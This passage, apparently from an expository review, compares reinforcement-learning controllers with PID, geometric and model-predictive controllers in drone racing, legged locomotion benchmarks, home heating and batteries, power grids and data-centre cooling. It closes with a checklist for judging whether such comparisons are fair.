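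MPC finished last after tuning. Giving it the upcoming path reduced its error on the fresh flights from 0.370 to 0.268 metres, but PID's error was 0.231 metres without that information. Dao and colleagues suspect that MPC did poorly because they had limited how fast its commands could change. A policy that beats an MPC controller has therefore not necessarily beaten a strong optimizer.

### Learned and classical drone controllers on equal terms

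*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) examines how much of the reported advantage of learned quadrotor controllers comes from unequal treatment of the controllers being compared. In the main task, a simulated drone had to follow a looping path. The classical method was a geometric controller, which calculates the acceleration needed to return the drone to its path, then tilts the drone and sets its thrust to produce that acceleration. Its two nested loops work much like PID without the accumulated term, and it has eight gains to tune. The learned policy was a neural network trained on 200 million simulated steps.

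They identify three asymmetries that usually favor the learned policy:

- The objective. Training optimizes a policy for a written reward, while engineers often tune a geometric controller by hand until it flies well enough.
- The tuning data. A policy can practice on the kind of path it will fly, while engineers often tune the classical gains on a hovering drone and keep them for everything else.
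- Advance knowledge of the path. Many learned policies see the next few waypoints, while many versions of the geometric controller leave out the terms that anticipate the path's turns.

To remove these asymmetries, Kunapuli and colleagues used an automatic search to tune the geometric controller's eight gains on the same reward and paths as the learned policy, and gave both controllers the next ten waypoints. On a quadrotor with a rigid arm attached, the geometric controller then scored 13.79 out of 15. Withholding the path lowered that score by about 1.9 points, far more than tuning by hand (0.30) or tuning on hovering (0.10). An experimenter who showed the path only to the learned policy would have measured 13.62 for the policy and 11.94 for the geometric controller, and reported a clear win for learning. When both had the path, the geometric controller was slightly ahead.

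Of the twelve earlier papers in their survey, seven concern learned controllers, and four of those compare them with a geometric controller. None of the four tuned the geometric controller for the objective or on the paths to be flown, and none gave it full use of the upcoming path. In three of them, the learned policy also trained without such paths and without seeing the upcoming path, so only the objective was unequal. The fourth, on a method called DATT, gave the learned policy all three advantages. The survey shows that unequal comparisons are common, but not that the most serious asymmetry explains most of the published wins.

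The table gives average rewards over 1,000 simulated trials per task, with both controllers tuned and informed alike.

| Test | Learned policy | Geometric controller |
|---|---|---|
| Plain quadrotor | 14.20 | 13.45 |
| Quadrotor with an arm | 13.62 | 13.79 |
| 20% variation in mass, inertia and thrust, also in training | 13.56 | 12.16 |
| Realistic motors, also in training | 13.05 | 12.60 |
| Realistic motors, but only simple dynamics in training | 2.94 | 12.71 |

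Kunapuli and colleagues conclude that the geometric controller "outperforms RL on the reward objective", reversing earlier claims. Their table supports this only for the drone with an arm, where the controller's lead of 0.17 points is small compared with the standard deviation of 1.28 between trials. On the plain quadrotor, the learned policy did better on reward, position error and heading error, and its shortfall from the maximum reward was about half that of the geometric controller. Their more modest conclusion, that the gap is much smaller than earlier papers suggested, fits the results better.

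After a large disturbance, the learned policy returns to the path faster than the geometric controller but keeps a small permanent offset, while the geometric controller's error shrinks to zero. A short trial therefore favors the policy, and a long one favors the geometric controller.

This difference can be decisive when time is short. In one test, the drone had to catch a thrown ball with its arm. With 0.79 seconds to reach the ball, the learned policy caught 65% of the balls and the geometric controller 30%. With 1.53 seconds, the figures were 100% and 49%, and with 1.99 seconds, 99% and 97%. The geometric controller's misses are more likely due to its structure than to its tracking the drone's center of mass instead of the tip of the arm, because a second policy with the same limited view caught 85% with 1.53 seconds available.

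The last row of the table matters most for a safety-critical role. A policy trained on simple dynamics, in which motors respond instantly and without limits, performed far worse when tested with realistic motors, probably because it had learned to jump between extreme commands that such motors can't follow. The geometric controller's performance barely changed. If the two cases with realistic motors were the only possibilities, choosing the policy over the controller would gain 0.46 points when the training simulator was right and lose 9.77 when it was wrong. An engineer who cared only about average reward would need to be more than 95% sure of the simulator before choosing the policy. A first flight on real hardware would probably expose a failure this large, but a milder mismatch could go unnoticed for longer.

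All of these trials were simulated. They show how to compare learned and classical controllers, but the classical controller was not an optimizer, so we can't tell from them how a well-built model predictive controller would have performed.

### Comparisons that are unfair to learning

A comparison can also be unfair to the learned policy. In a field comparison of home energy controllers, Ruddick found that RL scored worst, but each policy had trained on only three months of past data and then ran for 12 days in each house. In an earlier simulated study that Ruddick cites, RL needed about 18.6 weeks to reach 95% of MPC's performance and about two years to match it. The field result shows that RL is a poor choice when someone needs good control within a fortnight, but it is little evidence of how well a policy performs once it has had time to learn.

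A small training budget can also make RL look worse than it is. Zhao and colleagues trained their policies for 9 to 25 minutes on a laptop. Their water tank policy trained for 100,000 steps, one two-thousandth as many as the drone policy. In another of their cases, a hand-tuned rule for cooling a building before the expensive hours saved 12.0%, while the learned policy saved only 5.6%. Longer training or better settings might have closed that gap, so the result is weak evidence against RL in general.

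Results also depend on chance, because training involves random choices determined by a starting number called the seed. The water-tank policy saved 7.8% with one seed and 4.0% with the other, while the tuned rule saved 6.3%. A study that used only one seed could therefore have found the learned policy either better or worse than the rule.

Some studies compare a learned policy with an oracle, an MPC that knows the future. Losing to an oracle doesn't show that the policy is worse than an MPC that could actually be deployed. *Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* (2024) reports a 48-day home energy test that included an ordinary MPC among the competitors and used a separate, simulated MPC with perfect forecasts as a benchmark. No competitor came close to the benchmark, including the ordinary MPC. For a battery that trades electricity, *Cost-Aware Reinforcement Learning with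 Action Masking and Projection for Battery Energy Storage* (2026) gives MPC the same price forecast as the learned policy and fixes the settings of a rule-based controller before the test begins.

The opposite error is to weaken MPC by letting it plan only one step ahead. *Should we use model-free or model-based control?* (2024) objects that such a controller is greedy and gains nothing from planning. In the heated room, this controller left the heater off.

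### Simple controllers on locomotion benchmarks

For years, researchers judged new RL algorithms largely by how well they made figures walk, hop and swim in the physics simulator MuJoCo. In *Towards Generalization and Simplicity in Continuous Control*, Rajeswaran, Lowrey and colleagues (2017) trained policies much simpler than deep networks on six of these tasks. Linear policies, in which each motor command is a weighted sum of the sensor readings, were competitive on most of them, even though the tasks had looked hard enough to need deep networks. Slightly richer policies, which first pass the readings through sine functions with fixed random parameters, beat the published neural-network scores on five.

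One reason for this was that each run began with the figure upright and close to its normal stride, so a policy needed to master only a narrow range of situations. A small push made the trained walker fall, and it couldn't get up. When training began from more varied positions, including lying on the ground, policies learned to stand up and walk. The simple policies remained competitive, although a purely linear one walked less efficiently.

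Mania, Guy and Recht (2018), in *Simple random search provides a competitive approach to reinforcement learning*, simplified the training as well. Their method starts with a table of weights $M$ for a linear policy, nudges it in $N$ random directions $\delta_i$, and runs the policy once with each nudge added and once with it subtracted. If $r$ is the total reward of a run, the update is

$$M\leftarrow M+\frac{\alpha}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[r(M+\nu\delta_i)-r(M-\nu\delta_i)\big]\,\delta_i$$

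where $\nu$ is the size of the nudge, $\alpha$ the step size and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the rewards. The weights move towards the nudges that helped. The full method also rescales the sensor readings and can ignore the least useful directions. On the humanoid, the most complex figure, it found policies that scored above 11,500, the highest published result at the time, with at most a fifteenth of the computing that the fastest rival needed.

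Training took little computation, so Mania and colleagues could repeat it with 100 seeds, when three to six were usual. On most tasks, about 70% of the runs succeeded, but only 20% did on one of the walkers. Mania and colleagues also found a flaw in the scoring. The humanoid earned 5 points for every step it stayed upright, so it could collect almost 5,000 points in a run by standing still, and earlier papers had counted scores not far above that as success.

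The comparison between random search and deep RL had its own bias. The researchers chose random search's settings on the same three seeds they used for the main comparison, and took the rival methods' scores from published papers. Even so, one deep RL algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), was already ahead on two tasks. On the simulated cheetah task, SAC scored about 11,500 and random search scored 5,024. But *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) suggests that the benchmarks reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than learning to walk.

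Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023) went further in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks* and removed the sensor readings from the policy. Each joint follows a repeating wave with its own height, offset and timing, and a search adjusts these few numbers to maximize the reward. The method matched PPO, a widely used deep RL algorithm, across five tasks. SAC, another deep RL algorithm, scored far higher than the method on four of them (10,538 against 2,400 on the cheetah, for example) and scored lower only on swimming.

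In simulation, SAC reached 0.81 metres per second and the waves reached 0.55. On a real four-legged robot the size of a cat, the waves reached 0.36 but SAC managed only 0.04, because its jerky commands did not suit the motors. Raffin and colleagues had deliberately trained without domain randomization and without adjusting the reward to discourage jerky motion. The test is therefore a good demonstration of why those techniques matter, but a poor estimate of what a full RL effort would achieve. The waves also can't respond to a push, since they receive no signal that the robot is falling.

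Later work on legged robots has favored learning. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), training entirely in simulation is now widely used to build controllers for walking and for getting up after a fall. The review credits careful design, including accurate models of the motors, and notes that RL often still needs extensive work on the reward. The simple controllers had shown that the benchmarks were too easy to justify deep networks, but it would have been wrong to conclude in 2018 that walking robots would not need deep RL.

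### A checklist for reading a comparison

1. Which baselines are present? A saving over the existing rule may only show that the rule was poor. Without an oracle, nobody can tell how much improvement was left to find.
2. Did every controller get a similar tuning effort, on the same objective and the same kind of task? The number of settings tried is not enough, because the range of the search can also decide the winner.
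3. Did every controller have the same measurements, forecasts and knowledge of the path ahead? Perfect forecasts for everyone are equal but still unrealistic, and may favor whichever controller relies on them most.
4. Did the researchers fix all settings before they saw the test results? Dao and colleagues recorded theirs in advance and then repeated the evaluation under 50 new sets of conditions.
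5. How many times did they train the policy, and how did they pick the one they tested? An operator installs a single policy, so the selection method has to find a good one reliably. A high average over many seeds doesn't ensure that.
6. How many trials ended in failure? In Dao and colleagues' simulations, the untuned sliding-mode controller had no failures in its first 50 flights and two in the next 50. After 50 flights without failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 7.1%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to one in 10,000 would take about 37,000 flights without failure.
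7. Did the tests include conditions that were missing from training, such as slower motors or a faulty sensor? Each controller should face the same ones.
8. Did the tests include computing time? Four versions of MPC completed a sudden manoeuvre when their commands took effect instantly. With the delays that Dao and colleagues had measured on a desktop computer, three of them lost control. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations removed the failures on the small onboard computer they also tested.
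9. Does the score measure the harm that matters in the role? A controller can have the lower average error and still be the one that crashes more often.

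## Evidence from buildings, batteries and power grids

In buildings, researchers have run learned controllers and MPC on the same real equipment. They can do this because a poor decision about a heat pump usually just wastes electricity or leaves someone cold. Even so, field tests are rare. In *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) found only four earlier field experiments with RL in homes, lasting 43 days in total.

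### A heat pump in an occupied house

Mulayim and colleagues ran an MPC controller and an RL controller for about a month each in an occupied 1920s house in Indiana. A heat pump warms the house, with inefficient electric resistance heating as a backup. Both controllers worked in the supervisory layer above an ordinary thermostat and could not command the heat pump directly. Once an hour, each planned 24 hours ahead and sent the thermostat a setpoint, the indoor temperature its plan predicted for the next hour.

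The two controllers shared a physical model of the indoor temperature $T$:

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=\frac{1}{C}\big[h_w\,(T_w-T)+h_o\,(T_o-T)+Q_h+Q_e\big]$$

Here $C$ is the heat capacity of the house, $T_w$ the temperature of its walls and floors, and $T_o$ the outdoor temperature. The two $h$ terms measure how easily heat flows between the indoor air and the walls and floors, and between the indoor air and the outdoors. $Q_h$ is the heating, and $Q_e$ is the heat from sunshine, appliances and people. For the MPC, an engineer estimated the parameters in stages, using only night-time data for some of them, and trained a separate model to predict $Q_e$ from the weather and the time. The RL controller estimated all its parameters at once and used a simpler formula, $Q_e=A_{eff}I_{sol}$, which multiplies the strength of the sunlight by an effective window area.

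The RL controller first learned to imitate the existing controller from a month of records. Every midnight during the trial, it adjusted the physical parameters to predict temperatures better, and adjusted the weights on comfort and energy to increase a reward modelled on the MPC's objective.

This learned controller was still transparent, because it solved an optimization over a written model at every step. During the trial, the learned parameter $A_{eff}$ became negative, which would mean that sunshine cools the house. An engineer could immediately see the error. A neural policy that had learned the same mistake would have had no such parameter to inspect. The trial is therefore good evidence about learning an optimizer's parameters, but it provides almost no evidence about replacing the optimizer with a network.

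| | Existing controller | MPC | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy saved at equal outdoor temperature | – | 20% | 22% |
| Energy saved at equal indoor-outdoor difference | – | 12.7% | 7.3% |
| Occupants predicted to be dissatisfied | 7.6% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Usable days | 65 | 23 | 23 |

RL leads in the first row partly because it kept the house colder. The existing controller held 21 °C, while the schedule for RL and MPC was set to 20 °C by day and 18 °C at night, and RL sometimes went a degree below that by day. The second row corrects for this by comparing energy use at the same difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, and MPC leads on that measure. RL's comfort figure improves to about 10% when calculated from the thermostat's sensor instead of the one in the air duct.

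Neither ranking is certain. The 95% interval for RL's comfort-adjusted saving is −1% to about 15%, which includes MPC's estimate of 12.7%. In addition, the MPC data come from February and March 2023 and the RL data from January and February 2025, so the weather and the household's habits may have differed.

The controller learned a useful preference that was not in its objective. The reward penalized every kilowatt-hour equally, but the controller learned to penalize backup heating far more than the heat pump. This came partly from imitating the old controller, which rarely used the backup.

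RL's clearest advantage was that it took less labour to set up. Mulayim and colleagues roughly estimate that setting up the algorithm in another house would take about two engineer-days for RL and five for MPC, plus about four days for sensors in either case. The RL figure comes from work on a simulated building. MPC's extra days also made its model more accurate. When the team later reused the MPC's fitting code for cooling without hand-tuning, the work took two days, but the model was too inaccurate to deliver comparable savings. At more than $1,000 per engineer-day, a single day of setup could cost as much as the house saves on energy in several years.

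Failures of outside services and measurement systems interrupted the RL controller five times, for about seven days in total, and each repair took half a day to two days. Such failures can stop any controller, but they do more damage to one that is still learning. If a setpoint never reaches the thermostat, the log pairs it with temperatures it did not cause, and the midnight update trains the controller on a false example. A controller with fixed parameters, learned or not, avoids this problem. Mulayim and colleagues now recommend reading each setpoint back from the thermostat before learning from it. They also cite a test in a commercial building where communication errors caused the controllers to fail more often than the algorithms did. In that test, a form of MPC based on recorded data saved just over 50% and RL saved 48%.

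### Batteries and car chargers in four test houses

*Real-world validation of safe reinforcement learning* did include an opaque policy and tested all the controllers over the same weeks. The four "houses" had real batteries, solar panels and grid connections, but nobody lived in them. Electric heaters stood in for household appliances and a charging car. The controllers swapped houses every day so that none could benefit from a better battery or a sunnier roof. The test ran for 67 days, but the researchers discarded 19 of them because of server restarts, unresponsive batteries, tripped breakers and missing data.

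Two of the four controllers followed rules that a person can read. Under the handwritten rules, the battery stored surplus solar power and released it when the house needed it, and the car charged at full power as soon as someone plugged it in. A program called TreeC produced the other set by searching for good decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions about the measurements that ends in an action. TreeC represents each tree as a list of numbers that set the questions, thresholds and actions. It simulates a thousand trees on three months of data, uses the best ones to guide its choice of the next thousand, and repeats this a thousand times. It then removes branches that hardly affect the cost. One of the resulting trees charged the battery when electricity was close to its lowest price of the day, and otherwise followed the handwritten rule.

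The third controller was an MPC with learned forecasts of solar power, household demand and car use. The fourth was a neural policy trained by RL, and it kept learning during the test.

| Controller | Measured cost | Simulated cost, same days | Energy drawn or fed in above the grid limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten rules | €171.7 | €166.6 | 408.4 Wh |
| TreeC | €171.7 | €169.9 | 27.1 Wh |
| MPC | €172.8 | €157.8 | 295.5 Wh |
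| RL | €216.1 | €208.6 | 593.9 Wh |

The first three controllers' costs were within 0.6% of each other, and RL cost 25.5% more. With an oracle, the bill would have been about €138, a fifth less than with even the best controllers.

Despite the near tie, the MPC cost about 5% less than the handwritten rules in simulation, and the researchers traced much of its lost advantage to software mistakes. At the start of one day, the MPC had no record that a car had just arrived. After a meter failed, its data came back in the wrong order, and the MPC planned for solar power in the middle of the night. When the researchers added the mistakes they had found to the simulation, the MPC's cost rose from €157.8 to €165. They say they would have struggled to notice these errors without a simulator. The mistakes were in the data the optimizer received, so reading its objective would not have revealed them.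 Its written constraints also contained errors, including a battery model that was too optimistic at low charge and a grid limit that the researchers lowered from 9.2 to 8.7 kW halfway through.

TreeC had a different problem, because it was trained on data from January to March and tested from April to June. In one house, its tree charged the battery from midnight until the next afternoon, which may be sensible in winter, when there is little sun, but is wasteful in spring. Anyone who read the tree could see this schedule, and in simulation, replacing it with the handwritten battery rule saved €10.5, enough to put TreeC ahead of the rules.

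The RL policy also had little time to learn, and its settings suited the job poorly. Its reward left out the monthly charge for peak power, which was part of both the bill and the MPC's objective. Its discount factor was 0.7 per quarter-hour, so a euro saved two hours later counted for about 6 cents, although a battery saves money by storing energy for hours. The researchers took that value from an earlier tuning study and did not choose it to handicap RL. The missing peak charge explains little of the cost gap, because most of RL's extra cost was fees and taxes on imported electricity. RL imported 992 kWh, while the other controllers imported between 595 and 695 kWh.

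The case for RL here rests on cost rather than performance. If the policy improved steadily and matched the MPC after two years, learning would cost about €334 per house. That could still be less than paying an engineer to build an MPC for each house. It would not be worthwhile at a factory, where the same percentage loss would amount to far more money.

The figures in the last column of the table don't show that opacity caused RL's violations. All four controllers had the same safety layer, which corrected their commands every five seconds, and the handwritten rules still broke the limit by more than the MPC did. Many of the violations happened because batteries lost power at low charge in ways their manufacturers had not documented.

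### Five hundred simulated dwellings

In a 2026 thesis, Ruddick, the developer of TreeC, compared three of these approaches on a much larger scale, leaving out RL. He simulated a year in 500 dwellings chosen to represent Belgian housing, with electric heating, hot water and cars in place of fossil fuels. Under simple rules, the average bill was €2,021. An oracle saved €177.4, the most attainable, while an MPC with realistic forecasts saved €116.6 (66% of that) and TreeC saved €82.5 (47%). For most households, neither MPC nor TreeC would save enough to cover a commercial system, which costs €280 to €680 to buy and up to €360 a year in fees.

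The MPC saved more money partly by relying on forecasts of how long each car would stay plugged in, which were wrong by more than seven hours on average. It left the car less than 65% charged in 6.6% of charging sessions, compared with 0.7% for TreeC. A household that needed the car that evening might prefer to pay more for a fuller battery.

The thesis also found that if all 500 dwellings used MPC, many would heat during the last few minutes of a cheap hour, because heat bought then has the least time to leak out. Each controller would solve its own problem correctly, but together they would produce sharp peaks in demand that could overload local lines. TreeC's coarser rules gave smoother total demand. The peaks are easy to explain because MPC's objective is written down, but discovering them would require simulating the whole neighbourhood, since no test of a single house would reveal them.

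### Why simulation studies disagree

In *Comparison of Optimal Control Techniques for Building Energy Management*, Arroyo, Spiessens and Helsen (2022) found that MPC outperformed RL even under conditions unusually favorable to RL. They simulated a family house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating, using BOPTEST, a set of detailed building simulators with standard tests. They tried 15 versions of MPC and 18 of RL, which differed in the learning algorithm, the network and the information supplied. The RL policies trained on the test building itself for 300,000 steps, more than eight years at one step per quarter-hour. The MPC had to use a simplified model with 20 parameters, fitted to two weeks of data.

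None of the RL versions matched the MPC, and most had difficulty keeping the house comfortable. Perfect forecasts helped the MPC, but many of the RL policies received them too. However, Arroyo and colleagues changed one RL setting at a time from a single starting point, so they could have missed a good combination. The perfect forecasts may also have favoured MPC, because they reduced the benefit of RL's ability to learn how its surroundings vary. A hybrid that replaced most of the MPC's planning horizon with a learned estimate of future cost performed about as well as MPC.

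Ruddick ran TreeC on the same house and got results close to those of the MPC. His best-scoring tree for one of the tests kept the room at about 21.2 °C, just above the 21 °C minimum for hours when the family was home. The optimizer's forecasts and hourly planning had improved the results very little in this house.

In *Advanced Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump Control in Residential Buildings*, Demirel, Ekin and colleagues (2026) report that their best RL policy beat a well-tuned MPC by 1% in simulation, on a task where only temperature mattered. The score for each step was $e^{-|T-T_{set}|}$, where $T_{set}$ is the desired temperature.

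| Task | Best RL | MPC | MPC with perfect forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | 269.9 | 266.9 | 280.5 |
| Temperature and electricity cost | 242.9 | 246.7 | 260.3 |

The abstract describes RL's gain as a reduction in cost, but the gain came on the temperature task, which did not include prices. On the combined task, which also counted electricity, the MPC scored higher, although the uncertainty ranges overlap. The RL score reported for each task is the best of 16, from four algorithms each tried with four choices of inputs. Three of the 16 beat the MPC on the temperature task, and none did on the combined task.

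The two methods also had different objectives in the temperature comparison. RL was trained on the exponential score, while the MPC minimized the absolute temperature error. An error that grows from 0 to 1 °C lowers the score by 0.63 points, but one that grows from 4 to 5 °C lowers it by only 0.01. The MPC's objective weighted both increases equally. That mismatch could easily produce a 1% difference, so the study shows that RL can come close to MPC in a simple building, but not that RL is better.

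The simulated building was very simple, with one heat capacity and one path for heat to escape. Arroyo and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement in the literature to such models. Heating changes the temperature immediately in these models, so a policy quickly learns which actions earn rewards. In a real house, floors and walls store heat and release it over days, so the reward for a good decision arrives late. Many earlier studies also placed a backup controller between the policy and the heater, and credited the policy with preventing the worst discomfort when the backup had done so.

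Weak baselines explain more of the disagreement. Goldfeder, Guerra Trigo and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Performance of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Control Buildings Efficiently*, trained two RL policies for a simulated office building. On the two weeks used for training, the policies scored −119 and −115, against −168 for the existing schedule, and they stayed ahead in weeks from August to November. The researchers then averaged one policy's actions over each week and held the settings constant, which still beat the existing schedule. The averages came from the policy's run through the same weather, so an engineer could not have known them exactly in advance, but a schedule that loses to constant settings is a weak baseline. Goldfeder and colleagues also concluded that the schedule was inefficient, and they did not test an MPC.

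Competitions avoid some of these problems, because each team tunes its own method and the organizers keep the final test secret. Teams in the 2022 CityLearn Challenge ran the batteries of simulated solar-powered homes to reduce cost, emissions and strain on the grid. Ruddick reports that 105 teams took part. The winner combined RL with an MPC that planned for several possible futures, an ordinary MPC came third, and no purely RL entry finished near the top.

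### Power grids

Learned controllers are more promising on larger grids, because some decisions there must be made within seconds and some involve too many switches for any optimizer to try every combination. Nearly all the published comparisons were done in simulation.

An early comparison favoured RL. In *Reinforcement Learning Versus Model Predictive Control* (2009), Ernst, Glavic and colleagues used both methods to damp the oscillations of a generator connected to a grid. MPC used the system's equations, while RL used only recorded trajectories and their objective values. RL proved competitive even though a good model was available. This refutes the idea that MPC must always win, but it reveals little about a national grid because the test system was tiny and free of random disturbances.

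Ernst later helped design ANM6-Easy, a small simulated grid with a solar plant, a wind farm, a large battery and three groups of consumers. The controller must keep voltages and line loads within limits while wasting little energy. Ruddick reports these scores, where lower is better.

| Controller | Average score |
|---|---|
| MPC with perfect forecasts | 14.4 |
| TreeC | 19.2 |
| SAC (deep RL) | 35.6 |
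| PPO (deep RL) | 120.9 |
| MPC with constant forecasts | 127.7 |
| Random actions | 12,875 |

Excluding four bad training runs lowers SAC's average to 16.2. Ruddick considers this the fairer figure because TreeC keeps the best of five runs. Random actions collapsed the grid in all 200 trials, while all the other methods consistently prevented collapse.

This grid repeats the same daily cycle. A learned policy can pick up the pattern, while an MPC with constant forecasts plans for the evening using the afternoon's values. An engineer could correct this by using yesterday's values as today's forecast. Without that controller in the comparison, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from learning and how much from an unrealistically poor forecast. The result therefore doesn't show that learning beats every MPC that lacks perfect forecasts.

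Learning has a firmer advantage in speed. Grid operators repeatedly solve the optimal power flow problem, which means finding how much each generator should produce to meet demand at the lowest cost without overloading the lines. In *DeepOPF* (2019), Pan, Zhao and Chen trained a neural network on solved examples of a simplified version of this problem. The network produced answers about a hundred times faster than a conventional solver, at almost the same cost, and a further step corrected any answer that broke the limits. That speed is valuable when an operator has to examine thousands of possible failures before the next decision, but it matters little for a single solution that the solver can deliver in time. A network trained to copy an optimizer also can't be expected to find cheaper answers than the optimizer.

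Operators can also relieve an overloaded line by changing how lines connect at substations. With 100 on-off switches there are about $10^{30}$ arrangements, so a learned policy that suggests a few good ones could be very useful. The French transmission operator RTE has run competitions on this task, which Marot, Donnot and colleagues describe in *Learning to Run a Power Network Challenge* (2021). Strong entries used learning to narrow the search, combined it with handwritten rules, and tried out candidate actions in a physical simulator before choosing one.

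None of these grid results comes from a live control room, so they are not evidence that any grid operator lets a learned policy dispatch generators or switch transmission lines without a person's approval. The learned controllers in the houses did act without anyone approving each command.

### Data-centre cooling

The best-known case of a learned system acting on its own at industrial scale is the cooling of Google's data centres. At first, the system recommended settings and operators decided whether to use them. In 2018, Google and its AI company DeepMind announced in *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* that the system now applied the settings itself. Every five minutes, neural networks predict how possible actions would affect energy use, and the system picks the action with the lowest predicted use among those that meet a list of safety limits.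 The local control system checks the command again, and operators can take over at any time. Google reported average savings of about 30%, but gave no comparison with a conventional MPC.

This system also uses an optimizer rather than an opaque policy. Its predictions are opaque, but its objective and limits are written down. Lazic, Lu and colleagues took a similar approach to controlling the air on a server floor in *Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (2018). They learned a simple model from a few hours of experiments and used it in a model-predictive controller, which improved on the existing PID controllers.

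### Which failures can hurt people

Most of the field evidence comes from roles that are not safety-critical.

| Role | Likely result of a bad decision | Safety-critical? |
|---|---|---|
| Setpoints for home heating | Discomfort, higher bills | Usually not, unless someone frail depends on the heat |
| Home batteries and car chargers | Higher bills, an uncharged car, a tripped breaker | Usually not, while separate protection works |
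| Data-centre cooling | Lost service, damaged equipment | Can be, depending on what the servers support and what protects them |
| Voltage control, dispatch and switching on a transmission grid | Overloads, possibly a blackout | Yes |

The second row depends on equipment outside the controller. During the test in the four houses, the main breaker of one house blew because the power had been too high for too long. The safety layer had assumed that the loads drew only active power, the part that does useful work, and had ignored the additional current they needed. The breaker's protection did not depend on this assumption. The researchers corrected the formula halfway through the experiment and lost two days of data. On a transmission grid, protective devices also disconnect overloaded lines, but each disconnection pushes power onto the remaining lines and can overload them too.

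## Evidence from drones, legged robots and driverless cars

Learned policies have their best results on drones and legged robots, though optimizers have since closed much of the gap. These machines need much faster control than a heat pump, whose controller can take an hour over each decision because a house changes temperature slowly. A racing drone can hit a gate within a fraction of a second, and a walking robot can fall almost as fast. Both are also harder to model than a house, because air and ground act on them in complicated ways.

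### A drone race between two optimizers and a neural network

In *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing*, Song, Romero and colleagues (2023) flew a small quadrotor through seven gates in a hall with motion-capture cameras. The course is called Split-S, after a manoeuvre in which the drone flies through one gate and immediately dives back through another directly below it.

They compared three controllers. Trajectory tracking is an optimizer that works in two stages. Before the flight, hours of computation produce the fastest possible trajectory, which fixes where the drone should be at every instant. During the flight, MPC keeps the drone as close to that schedule as it can. Contouring control follows a path through the gates without a schedule. At every step it decides how fast to fly, balancing progress along the path against staying close to it.

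The learned policy had neither a path nor a schedule. It was a small neural network that read the drone's velocity, its attitude and the positions of the next two gates. RL trained it in simulation, with a reward at each step for getting closer to the next gate:

$$r(k)=\lVert g-p(k-1)\rVert-\lVert g-p(k)\rVert-0.01\,\lVert\omega(k)\rVert$$

Here $g$ is the centre of the gate, $p$ the drone's position and $\omega$ its rate of rotation. A collision cost 10 points.

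All three controllers relied on the same simple model of the drone. Song and colleagues tested them on that model with some random variation, in a detailed aerodynamic simulator and on the real drone. Each cell gives the average lap time and the share of runs completed.

| Test | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
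| Detailed simulator | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

On the simple model, trajectory tracking was the fastest and the least reliable. The fastest trajectory uses all the thrust the motors can give, so a drone that drifts off it has no spare thrust to correct its course. The real drone crashed immediately after launch.

With a more powerful drone, a learned policy reached 108 km/h and beat three professional pilots, including a former league world champion, on a course they had practised for a week. The policy received the drone's nearly exact position from the cameras and reacted faster than the pilots could. A drone outdoors would have to estimate its position from its own sensors, so these results apply to control with nearly perfect measurements.

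### A better objective or a better optimizer

The policy might have won because RL is better at optimizing a given objective, or because the policy was trained on a better objective. Song and colleagues ran two experiments to distinguish between these explanations.

In one experiment, researchers trained an RL policy on the MPC's own objective, the squared distance from the scheduled trajectory, with the same weights. The policy followed the trajectory less accurately than the MPC in both simulators, so RL was the weaker optimizer. Both controllers flew the optimal lap of 4.9 seconds on the simple model, and both failed on the detailed one.

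In the other experiment, the researchers kept the RL algorithm and changed the objective, this time without domain randomization. In the detailed simulator, a policy trained to follow the schedule failed, while one trained to make progress towards the gates got through all of them.

The objective strongly affects how the drone responds to disturbances. If a gust pushes it half a metre off course, the tracking objective rewards a return to the schedule, even if there is a better way to the gate and the motors are too weak to catch up. Under the gate-progress objective, the drone heads for the gate from wherever it is.

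The MPC could not use that objective, because its solver needs a smooth function and the target jumps whenever the drone passes a gate. Song and Scaramuzza (2024), in *Agile Robotics*, attribute all of the MPC's disadvantage to this need for smoothness, which forces engineers to split the task into a plan and a controller that follows it.

The experiments did not test an optimizer with the gate-progress objective, so they show that a better objective helps RL, but not that only RL can use one. The policy had also trained with the real drone's measured delay, while Song and colleagues acknowledge that a plan that ignores delay can make the controller fail. Kunapuli and colleagues found that many drone comparisons gave the competing controllers unequal information of this kind.

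### When finishing matters more than speed

In a safety-critical role, unlike in a race, completing the flight matters more than speed. In an earlier study, a team that included two of Song's co-authors had flown the trajectory tracker on the same course with thrust capped below the motors' maximum. It completed every run, at 6.12 seconds a lap. An expert had also tuned contouring control by hand to fly reliably at 5.8 seconds a lap.

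The learned policy was 0.77 seconds a lap faster than the capped tracker but failed in 15% of its runs. If a run is three laps, the policy saves about 2.3 seconds, so the risk is worth taking only if a crash loses less than about 15 seconds. That may be true in a race, but it isn't true for a drone carrying medicine over a crowd, where the slower, optimizer-based tracker is the better choice of the two.

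This result doesn't show that optimizers are safer in general, because the tracker had a safety margin while the policy flew at full thrust. A policy trained with less thrust, or with a heavier penalty for collisions, might also have finished every time.

A better test fixes the completion rate and then compares speed. *Learning to Tune Pure Pursuit in Autonomous Racing* (2026) did this with small race cars, running each controller at the fastest speed setting at which it still finished all ten laps. The fastest controller used pure pursuit, a readable steering rule that aims the car at a point some distance ahead on the path, with a learned policy choosing that distance and the strength of the steering. It averaged 32.85 seconds a lap, compared with 41.35 for a fixed distance and 34.25 for a distance that grew in proportion to speed. So a one-line formula achieved more than four fifths of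 the learned policy's improvement over the fixed distance. The model predictive controller (MPC) took 48.06 seconds, slower than even the fixed-distance rule, so it was a weak baseline.

### How the optimizers caught up

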